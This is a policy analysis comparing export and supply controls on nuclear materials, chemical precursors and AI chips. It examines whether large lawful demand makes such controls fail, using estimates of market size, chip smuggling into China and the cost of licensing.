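# How the size of lawful civilian demand affects the durability of supply controls

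## Supply controls and the three markets compared

A supply control is a rule that restricts who may make, sell, export or hold an input needed for a dangerous activity. Governments use supply controls when the activity is hard to detect. A weapons laboratory can fit in an ordinary building, but the producers and shippers of its materials are easier to find. Supply controls cover highly enriched uranium, the raw materials of nerve agents and the chips used to train advanced AI models.

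All three goods also have lawful buyers. Reactors run on enriched uranium, factories turn an ingredient of mustard gas into ink, and the chips that could help design a weapon also run the software that picks the next video in a social media feed. A common argument is that the number of lawful buyers determines how long a control can last. According to this argument, governments can maintain a control for decades if there are few such buyers, but it will leak or collapse if there are many. Here, a control is durable if, many years after it began, it still keeps forbidden buyers from getting a dangerous amount and no government has repealed it or made it meaningless through exceptions.

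### How a control works

Most supply controls have the same parts. A government publishes a list of goods. A seller who wants to ship a listed good applies for a licence and declares who will receive the good and what it will be used for. Officials refuse the application, approve it or approve it with conditions, and they may check on the buyer. Anyone who breaks the terms risks a fine, prosecution or a ban on further trade.

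In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. According to BIS, whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, the end user and the end use, and relatively few dual-use exports need one. Officials can visit a buyer before they grant the licence or after the goods arrive. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, says both visits are meant to confirm that the buyer is legitimate and reliable and that the goods are going to the use the licence allows.

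The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) reviewed the checks meant to keep restricted goods out of Russia and Belarus and found weaknesses in how BIS picks high-risk shipments, records its officers' findings and completes enforcement cases.

Lawful demand means purchases that the rules in force allow, with or without a licence, and illicit demand means purchases they forbid because of the buyer or the intended use. Diversion is the movement of a controlled good from the lawful channel to a forbidden user or use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a facility in Singapore buys AI chips under a valid licence, then reroutes them to China.

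### Nuclear materials

The quantity of concern is the amount of an input that a forbidden user needs to do the feared harm. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with at least 20 percent of the isotope uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a planning figure for these materials, called the significant quantity, of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU.

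The lawful buyers are mainly electric utilities, which use low-enriched uranium, and research reactors, some of which use highly enriched uranium (HEU). Few countries can supply them. Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, counts 15 countries with plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing spent fuel into plutonium, and fewer than ten that export the technology or reactors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons. The fear is that a state will use a civilian programme to hide work on a bomb, or that terrorists will obtain the material.

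Two bodies share responsibility for nuclear controls. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites and audits their material, a system called safeguards. Its mandate rests largely on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets them produce fissile material if inspectors can verify its peaceful use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of exporting governments that coordinate their conditions for selling nuclear materials and equipment.

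### Industrial chemicals

A precursor is a chemical that serves as raw material for a weapon agent, an explosive or a drug. Makers of plastics, pesticides, dyes and medicines buy precursors in volumes far larger than any in the nuclear trade. Thiodiglycol, for instance, goes into inks and is also a precursor of mustard gas. Governments fear that a state will rebuild a chemical arsenal inside its ordinary industry, or that a small group will buy enough for one attack.

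The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and sorts the chemicals of concern into three lists, with the tightest rules for those that have the least civilian use. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, visits commercial plants as well as military ones. Alongside the treaty, an informal group of governments called the Australia Group harmonises export controls on chemical and biological items. Each member enforces the common list through its own law.

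### AI accelerators

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Cloud companies and AI developers buy most of them, and banks, hospitals, retailers and universities use them through the cloud. The harms BIS fears in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) include better weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation.

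No treaty or international inspectorate covers these chips. The United States controls them through export rules aimed chiefly at China, which have developed unevenly since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) traces a long-run expansion "in fits and starts". In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing with tiers of countries. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS loosened the rules for China itself. It moved applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that include independent laboratory testing in the United States. Re-exports of the same chips from third countries to China still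 face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again by closing a gap that let Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres when they could not import them. A licence is now required when such a data centre gives companies headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would supply the same capacity). BIS also extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but excluded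 American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions.

The nuclear and chemical regimes mostly restrict what a product is used for, while the chip rules mostly restrict who can buy it. A Chinese online retailer that wants H200s may have no more military purpose than an American one. So the regulator partly decides how much lawful demand for chips there is, and BIS changed the amount in January 2026 by publishing a rule. BIS (2026) justified the change on commercial as well as security grounds, saying the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is a problem for any theory in which lawful demand is a fixed feature of a technology and controls adapt to it.

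### The argument in premises

Put as plainly as possible, the argument under test is this:

1. The more lawful demand a good has, the more a control on it costs in paperwork, delay and lost sales.
2. Those who bear the cost press for exemptions or repeal, so support for the control erodes.
3. The larger the lawful trade, the smaller the share of it that a forbidden user has to divert, and the harder the diversion is to notice.
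4. A control that lacks support, or that cannot catch diversion, stops denying dangerous amounts to forbidden buyers.
5. **So** controls on widely used goods do not last.

Eroding support and hidden diversion are separate arguments for the conclusion, so a critic has to rebut both. "Widely used" can also mean many buyers, many tonnes, a lot of money or many purposes, and a material can meet some of these criteria but not others. Uranium fuel, for example, is a large business, but its customers are a few hundred reactors and it has essentially one purpose.

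Harris gives an early version of the argument, building on a 2006 study by the US National Academy of Sciences. Harris ranks technologies from most to least governable: nuclear, with "limited" non-military applications, then biological, with "extensive" ones, then information technology, with "unlimited" ones. The ordering is plausible, but it is weak evidence about the effect of demand. Harris also ranks the technologies by their origins, by how hard the materials are to make, and by how much harm they can do, and nuclear technology is the easiest case on nearly all of these measures. With only three cases and factors that vary together, the comparison cannot show which factor makes a technology governable. It also omits chemicals, which have an enormous civilian trade and are covered by a treaty with inspections.

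For AI, the fullest statement of the argument is *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. It describes the nuclear regime as in effect an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. It argues that AI differs in three ways. AI is general-purpose, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. Its inputs are harder to withhold, since smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China and Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Its strategic value rises gradually, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. Only the first difference concerns lawful demand. The other two concern suppliers and the nature of the harm, and could be true of a good with hardly any civilian buyers.

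### Chips and uranium

Writers who resist the argument mostly compare chips with uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for controlling computing power on four properties, which do not include the number of lawful buyers. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are physical, so a seller can exclude a buyer. Computing power is easy to measure. A handful of firms dominate key steps in the supply chain.

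Sastry and colleagues set out the analogy between uranium and chips step by step in an appendix. Miners extract ore, mills turn it into yellowcake, and enrichment plants then produce either low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Factories likewise turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could in principle watch them. The authors concede that the analogy is loose. Chips do the processing, so they correspond to centrifuges more than to uranium, and data centres correspond to enrichment plants. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59.

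They also list ways in which chips are harder to control than nuclear material. Chips emit no radiation, so border detectors cannot find them. Bomb designs are of little use without fissile material, but anyone who obtains a trained model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can skip the training and the chips it required. Enriched uranium also has fewer uses than a capable model.

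That last concession, which they make in a footnote, is the critics' main point and deserves more room. Electricity is as general-purpose as computing, but uranium controls stop at the power station, so inspectors don't need to know what a household does with the current. With chips, the controlled good is itself general-purpose, so officials who want to separate harmful from harmless computing have to look at customers or workloads. The November 2026 rule does some of both, since it takes account of who owns the customer and exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products and posts.

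Hendrycks and colleagues go further than Sastry and colleagues and propose to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield, and they draw the same parallel with chemical precursors. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Buyers with good records could earn exemptions if they reported every resale. Officers would compare the chips on site with the declared inventory, and obsolete chips would go through verified disposal. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI reaches virtually every sector but do not treat this as an obstacle. One reason may be that they want to keep chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states, which would leave nearly all existing demand lawful. The American rules,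 by contrast, try to hold back the companies of the world's second-largest economy.

The two camps disagree less about durability than they appear to. AI Frontiers' commentary concedes that export controls give some time before competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to weaken many controls on computing power, and suggest that such controls may affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does. They also advise regulators to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, which would reduce the lawful trade that controls affect.

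### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe offer a rival account of what makes dual-use technology hard to govern. They study arms control agreements between states, across 24 technologies, and use two variables to explain the difficulties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether developers follow separate paths to them, whether users deploy them differently, and how quickly one converts into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring to catch cheating. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy, judged by its range of uses and how cheap each additional unit is. When integration is high, inspectors verifying one thing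 can learn a great deal about others, so states refuse to let them in. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" because catching cheating would require intrusive inspections that states won't accept.

Nuclear technology is indistinguishable but isolated. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use IAEA visits for industrial espionage, but the secrets at stake were nuclear ones. A tour of an enrichment plant gives away little about tanks or aircraft. Four of Vaynman and Volpe's codings bear on the argument here:

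| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | Low | Low | Low | Treaty with intrusive inspection |
| Chemical, 1850–2020 | Low | Low | High | Treaty with intrusive inspection |
| Biological, 1953–2020 | Low | Low | High | Treaty without verification |
| Cyber, 1969–2020 | Low | High | High | No agreement |

The chemical case is a problem for the simple argument because extensive civilian use did not prevent a treaty with inspections, although industry did press for limits on the inspections to protect trade secrets. The table is also a problem for Vaynman and Volpe. Chemical and biological technology have identical scores but different results, and the study puts biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it, so something other than the two variables separates them.

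Neither variable measures market size. Distinguishability does not depend on quantity, since the problem arises in full even in a country with a single enrichment plant. Integration is closer to market size, but it measures the variety of uses rather than tonnes or dollars. It also undermines controls through espionage, whereas the argument from lawful demand concerns cost, lobbying and concealment. A good with one very large civilian use would score low on range of uses, but controls on it would still burden many buyers.

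It is uncertain how far the theory applies to AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe leave microprocessors out of their data because a component is not a weapon, and a rule that one government imposes on its own exporters needs no inspection agreement with the country it targets. They do predict that efforts to control military AI through international institutions will face "insurmountable challenges", arguing that the signs of military use are hidden in source code that no state will show a rival. Counting chips in a building requires less access than reading code, but Sastry and colleagues warn that an on-site count could still expose other sensitive information.

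## How lawful demand is measured against illicit demand

Discussions of supply controls often refer to "the ratio" of lawful to illicit demand, which could mean at least four different numbers. The premise about cost depends on how much lawful trade a control affects, while the premise about concealment depends on how small a dangerous purchase is relative to all other sales. The same market can be large by one of these measures and small by the other.

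### Four measures

Let L stand for lawful purchases in a year, I for illicit purchases, T for annual throughput and Q for the quantity of concern.

- Market size = L, in tonnes, chips or dollars.
- Illicit share = I ÷ (L + I).
- Dangerous fraction = Q ÷ T.
- Buyer count = N, the number of separate lawful buyers (or of transactions, if officials check each sale rather than each customer).

A raw count of buyers is misleading when a few customers dominate. Economists correct for this by calculating an effective number of buyers, 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + …), where each s is one buyer's share of the market. For ten buyers with equal shares, the effective number is ten, but if one of them takes 90 percent of the market, it falls to about 1.2.

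A smuggled chip usually leaves the factory as an ordinary sale and is diverted later, so the sales figures already include it and the illicit share should be calculated as I ÷ T. Dividing that share by the dangerous fraction gives I ÷ Q, the number of dangerous amounts that forbidden buyers obtained in the year. To work, a control must keep this number below one, at least for any single buyer or group that can pool its purchases. An illicit share of 0.1 percent could therefore be low enough for one good but far too high for another.

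The illicit share is also hard to use to explain why controls last, because strict enforcement itself lowers it. The share leaves out purchases that the control deterred, so a low share could reflect either little illicit demand or a lot of unmet illicit demand.

### Nuclear materials

The nuclear figures depend heavily on whether the good in question is weapon-usable material or the service of enriching uranium.

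Research reactors and makers of medical isotopes use somewhere between 500 and 900 kg of highly enriched uranium (HEU) a year. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate that excludes a few fast power reactors in Russia and China whose fuel is enriched to more than 20 percent. The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. A thief seeking that amount would need 3 to 6 percent of the HEU that civilians use worldwide in a year, or roughly two to three weeks' supply. There are also few buyers. The US National Academies counted 74 civilian research reactors running on HEU in 2016.

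Civilian enrichment is a large industry, and the enrichment needed for one bomb can be calculated in separative work units (SWU). Engineers give each kilogram of uranium a value, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), where x is the fraction of uranium-235. The work needed is the value of the product plus the value of the leftover uranium (the "tails"), minus the value of the feed, each multiplied by its mass. With natural uranium as feed and tails of 0.3 percent, one kilogram of 90 percent HEU takes 218 kg of feed and about 193 SWU. The 28 kg needed for a bomb therefore takes roughly 5,400 SWU. The usual round figure is 5,000, and the exact number depends on how much uranium-235 is left in the tails.

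The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts world enrichment capacity at about 60 million SWU a year. One bomb's worth is therefore about one part in 12,000 of annual capacity. A single large power reactor uses fuel that takes more than 100,000 SWU a year to produce, as much as twenty bombs. A plant that starts from reactor fuel needs even less work per bomb. With feed at 4.5 percent and tails at the natural level, the same formula gives about 1,300 SWU, because most of the separative work goes into the first few percentage points of enrichment.

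Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is a niche civilian product, but the enrichment capacity that can make it has a large lawful market. The dangerous fraction for civilian HEU is about 500 times the one for enrichment. The claim that nuclear controls last because nuclear materials have few lawful uses therefore describes the HEU market but not the enrichment market, which has been under international inspection for about as long.

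Plutonium shows why stocks and flows need separate treatment. Britain, France, Russia and Japan together hold roughly 300 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium, nearly half of it unused in Britain. At 8 kg per significant quantity, that is enough for more than 37,000 bombs. The yearly flow is much smaller. France's reprocessing plant at La Hague, the main producer, separates about ten tonnes a year, and 8 kg is 0.08 percent of that. Because lawful demand for plutonium is weak, a measure based on market size would make it look safe despite the large stock that has to be guarded.

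The illicit share of demand is close to zero in the known cases. The largest well-documented seizure of stolen HEU, in Prague in 1994, involved about 2.7 kg, a tenth of what one bomb needs. But this measure leaves out the main danger, because states that have built bombs in secret have mostly made the material themselves. Their demand appears as purchases of equipment and know-how, if at all.

### Industrial chemicals

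Phosphorus trichloride is used to make herbicides, flame retardants and plastics additives, but it is also a precursor of nerve agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention places it in Schedule 3, which has the lightest rules of the three schedules. World production exceeds 300,000 tonnes a year. Much of that never reaches the open market because producers often convert it into other chemicals on the same site.

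The dangerous fraction depends on whom the control is meant to stop. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a few kilograms of impure sarin. A generous allowance of 100 kg of precursor for such an attack would be about 0.00003 percent of the yearly output of phosphorus trichloride. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of agents and precursors when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. A purchase of that size would be 0.4 percent of yearly output, more than ten thousand times the fraction for the cult's attack.

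Nobody has a credible estimate of illicit purchases of phosphorus trichloride, but illicit demand for acetic anhydride, a heroin precursor, can be estimated from heroin production. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimates world heroin output, which ran at around 500 tonnes a year in the years before the Taliban banned opium growing in 2022. Each tonne of heroin takes roughly one to three tonnes of acetic anhydride, which implies illicit demand of 500 to 1,500 tonnes a year. The lawful market is roughly two million tonnes a year, mostly for cellulose acetate, the fibre in cigarette filters, so illicit demand equals about 0.03 to 0.08 percent of lawful demand.

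The illicit share of acetic anhydride demand has changed for reasons unrelated to chemical controls. Afghan poppy cultivation fell by about 95 percent in the year after the poppy ban, which must have reduced traffickers' need for the chemical once their opium stocks ran down. A government that looked only at the illicit share might have wrongly attributed the change to customs enforcement.

Heroin also has no threshold, because each diverted tonne does about as much damage as the one before. Q therefore has no natural value, and the dangerous fraction has no clear meaning. A bomb does have a threshold, since it can't be built with half the material it requires.

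Data on the number of buyers are poor for both chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires plants that make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year to declare it, but it doesn't require this of plants that only consume the chemical, so no international body knows how many firms buy phosphorus trichloride.

### Lawful sales of AI chips

Sales of AI accelerators are worth far more than sales of the other goods. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier. At a recent price of roughly $200 per SWU, the world's enrichment capacity would be worth $12 billion a year, equal to about ten days of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

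Computing capacity is harder to count than dollars. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Epoch AI also puts the combined capacity of the chips sold at about 20 million H100-equivalents, though the match is a coincidence. Its *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for an H100. Most of these estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

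Epoch AI finds that the AI chip capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These growth rates and the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents imply that about 13 million came onto the market in 2025 and, if the pace held, more than 30 million in 2026. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

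The chip market is growing faster than any other market covered here. If the quantity of concern stays fixed, its share of the chip market falls by more than half every year, even if smugglers and regulators do nothing.

The right quantity of concern for AI chips is an open question. BIS's remote-access rule starts to apply at about 760 H100-equivalents, which was 0.006 percent of the capacity added in 2025. But a frontier AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI. If the concern is that a rival will train a leading model, 100,000 H100-equivalents is a more sensible figure, and the fraction rises to 0.8 percent. As with phosphorus trichloride, a user is nearly invisible at small scale but not at the scale of a state.

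Epoch AI calculates from its ownership data that five buyers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The effective number of owners, which is one divided by the sum of their squared shares, can therefore be no higher than about ten. Five equal shares of 14.2 percent give 1 ÷ 0.101, and including any other owner lowers the result. Demand for reactor fuel, which comes from around 440 power reactors in some thirty countries, is probably no more concentrated.

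The trend may have reversed since. In Nvidia's latest quarter, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products and other customers bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Other customers' purchases had grown by 195 percent in a year, which implies that the largest companies' share fell from about 69 to 56 percent. This matters for controls because known diversion has run mostly through smaller cloud companies and resellers.

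### Estimates of chip smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of illicit demand for AI chips. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and about a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways, by counting chips diverted from the lawful channel and by counting chips resold in China. The two counts should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful channel and reach a buyer in China.

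For diversion, the researchers listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They marked the total down because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for the cases that nobody had caught. Their median guess is that a quarter of diversion comes to light, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. (A footnote gives 60 percent as the upper end.)

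The resale estimate is the number of vendors in China multiplied by the number of chips each sells in a year. The assumed ranges were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. Assumed sales per vendor ranged from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when the United States banned the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. A further allowance covers chips that buyers import without a middleman.

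Simulations that drew random values for each input gave a median of 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for resale. The headline figure is an average of the two sets of draws, with more weight on diversion.

The estimate of diverted chips depends mostly on the assumed detection rate. Two cases, involving servers from the American maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. A rough reconstruction counts three-quarters of the first and half of the second, since those chips may not all have reached China. If the reports are 80 percent accurate, as Epoch AI's median assumes, about 150,000 H100-equivalents remain. Dividing by a detection rate of 25 percent gives 600,000. Detection rates of 80 percent and 10 percent give 190,000 and 1.5 million, a range close to the whole published interval for diversion. The 25 percent rate is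 a reasonable guess based on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but little chip-specific evidence supports it.

Epoch AI notes that averaging two skewed distributions raises the median and narrows the interval. The narrowing is justified if the two methods' errors are independent. But some cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the interval is probably too narrow.

Two other estimates are in the same region:

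| H100-equivalents smuggled | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The first estimate is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The lower figure in the table is Epoch AI's conversion to H100 equivalents, which reflects CNAS's assumption that about a third of the chips were older A100s. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, added its own estimate for 2025 to CNAS's 140,000, counting each chip as a full H100.

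The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model for its resale estimate. The estimates also change a good deal with each new case. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Customs records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices and chip mix of the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This one route could account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, although mismatched trade figures can have innocent causes.

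In the more recent *No Red Flags*, the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s, or more computing capacity if the chips were newer. A million H100s is above Epoch AI's median but within its interval, and the claim may also cover chips that arrived in 2026.

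### The choice of denominator

Smuggled AI chips can be a trivial or an alarming share of the total, depending on which total is used. Epoch AI's median estimate is equivalent to 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. It is also about 11 percent of the stock outside the five largest owners, where smugglers are likely to find a supplier. At the top of Epoch AI's interval, smuggled chips would have provided most of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

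The Chinese total is uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, made up of 460,000 lawfully imported, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and about 1 million that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A colleague independently reached nearly the same total by working backwards from the computing power needed to train and run Chinese models. On these figures, smuggled chips make up 25 percent of the capacity inside China and 16 percent of the total including rented chips.

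For premise 3, the world total is the right denominator because it shows how much lawful trade there is to hide illicit trade in. The Chinese total is better for judging whether the control works. A leak of 3 percent of the world total makes the control sound mostly effective, but the same chips are one-third of the Chinese total.

A third way to measure illicit demand is to count how many dangerous amounts it adds up to. Epoch AI's figure of 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents for 2025 would be enough for nearly five clusters of 100,000. But these chips reached China through dozens of vendors, often a few hundred at a time, and ChinaTalk questions how usable many of them are in large clusters, since Nvidia would not service them. Five clusters is therefore an upper bound, and the real number could be zero or one.

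### Goods forbidden by use and goods forbidden by buyer

Behind all these figures is a decision about which purchases count as illicit, and the three regimes make it in different ways.

Whether a purchase of phosphorus trichloride counts as lawful or illicit demand depends on its use. Selling it to a herbicide maker is lawful, while selling it to someone making sarin is a crime in nearly every country. Governments would have to abandon the Chemical Weapons Convention to change that, so the distinction stays the same for decades, and researchers can compare the illicit share of demand from one year to another.

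A purchase of AI chips is illicit because of who the buyer is, and only under American law. Epoch AI points out that reselling controlled chips is not illegal inside China. Sellers there advertise openly, unlike people selling nerve-agent precursors for use as poison, and this helps researchers measure illicit demand. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, with photographs and stock levels.

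When a purchase is illicit because of who the buyer is, a regulator can turn lawful demand into illicit demand overnight. This has happened repeatedly with Nvidia's sales to China. Chinese companies could buy the A100 until October 2022. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for them, with slower connections between chips, and BIS banned both a year later. The much weaker H20 followed in early 2024, and BIS restricted it in April 2025. On ChinaTalk's figures, about 95 percent of the computing capacity that China has bought lawfully from abroad came from chips that BIS later restricted.

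Whether a Chinese firm's chip order is lawful can depend on how many chips Americans want. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the United States lifted its restrictions on H20 exports in July 2025 and loosened those on the H200 in January 2026, on terms that include proof that the exports will not reduce the capacity available to American customers.

Even when the US permits chip sales to China, the Chinese government can block them. It restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after the US allowed them again, and Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to secwatch.observer. Epoch AI estimates that chips designed for China made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI chip sales while their export was legal. At today's volumes, that share would be worth well over $10 billion a quarter. Most of this demand is counted in neither L nor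 I because the chips are not bought.

Rented chips are the largest category to have moved recently from lawful to illicit demand. Epoch AI left them out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed renting at the time. The November 2026 rule could reclassify much of the roughly one million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, groups rented and smuggled chips together and finds that they probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. The difference between "a third" in April and "almost half" in November comes mainly from what each estimate counted, so a reader comparing them might wrongly conclude that smuggling had surged.

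The regimes differ in degree. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to trade Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, with countries outside the treaty, even for making ink. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that customers must open all their nuclear sites to inspection, which made previously forbidden sales of reactor fuel lawful. Such changes in what may lawfully be sold are rare in nuclear and chemical trade, but for AI chips there has been at least one every year since 2022.

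### How the ranking changes

| Good | Market size (per year) | Illicit share | Dangerous fraction | Lawful buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian HEU | 0.5–0.9 tonnes | Near zero in known cases | 3–6% | About 70 research reactors |
| Separated plutonium | About 10 tonnes separated at La Hague; stock about 300 tonnes | Near zero in known cases | 0.08% of La Hague's output; 0.003% of stock | A few power companies |
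| Uranium enrichment | Capacity of 60 million SWU, worth about $12 billion | No estimate | 0.008% | About 440 power reactors |
| Phosphorus trichloride | Over 300,000 tonnes | No estimate | 0.00003% (one attack); 0.4% (state arsenal) | No world count |
| Acetic anhydride | About 2 million tonnes | 0.03–0.08% | No threshold | No world count |
| AI accelerators | About 13 million H100-equivalents (2025) | About 3% (a third in China) | 0.006% (BIS threshold); 0.8% (frontier cluster) | Five companies own 71% |

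AI chips rank first by dollar value, by a wide margin, and civilian HEU ranks last. The chemicals rank first by weight. Chips also have the largest illicit share, about 40 to 100 times that of acetic anhydride, but the two shares measure different things because chip sales are illicit depending on the buyer and acetic anhydride sales are illicit depending on the use. If BIS licensed every civilian sale to China, the illicit share for chips would collapse without any change in where the chips go.

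Ranking by dangerous fraction gives a different order. The fraction is highest for civilian HEU, where the loss of one bomb's worth would be noticeable in the market. A frontier-scale cluster of chips and a state's chemical arsenal come next, at similar levels. Enrichment and chips at the BIS threshold are lower, and the precursor for a single chemical attack is far below the rest. If the list is ranked by number of buyers instead, chips move to the nuclear end.

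These orderings weaken the usual contrast between nuclear technology and AI. On the measure that matters most for concealment, a bomb's worth of enrichment is about a hundred times harder to notice than a frontier cluster's worth of chips. If a small dangerous fraction were enough to make a control fail, controls on enrichment should have failed first. Chips do stand out for their dollar value, which affects cost and lobbying, and for how often governments redraw the line between lawful and illicit buyers.

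## What controls cost lawful buyers and sellers

The dollar value of a market matters because lawful traders lose money whenever officials check, delay or refuse their sales. The argument under test depends on these losses growing with the size of the trade. Paperwork costs do grow roughly in this way, but they are usually a small part of the total. The rest depends mostly on which buyers a government forbids and on whether other buyers want the goods.

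### The parts of the cost

Every lawful sale of a listed good requires paperwork, however innocent the buyer. The seller has to classify the item, apply for a licence and keep records.

When a good earns money by the hour, waiting for a licence costs more than the paperwork. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) puts the median rental price of an Nvidia H200 at about $4.00 an hour at the end of 2025. At that price, a chip that would have been rented around the clock loses about $2,900 in rent, before electricity costs, if it waits 30 days for a licence. That is more than a tenth of the $27,000 that Chinese buyers were reportedly paying for one. By contrast, a month's delay for a drum of herbicide ingredient costs its owner only some storage and interest.

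When a control blocks a sale, the seller loses the price, minus whatever it saves by not making the good or earns by selling it to someone else. The buyer loses the difference between what the good was worth to it and the price. Companies usually publish their lost revenue, which tends to overstate the seller's loss and leaves out the buyer's.

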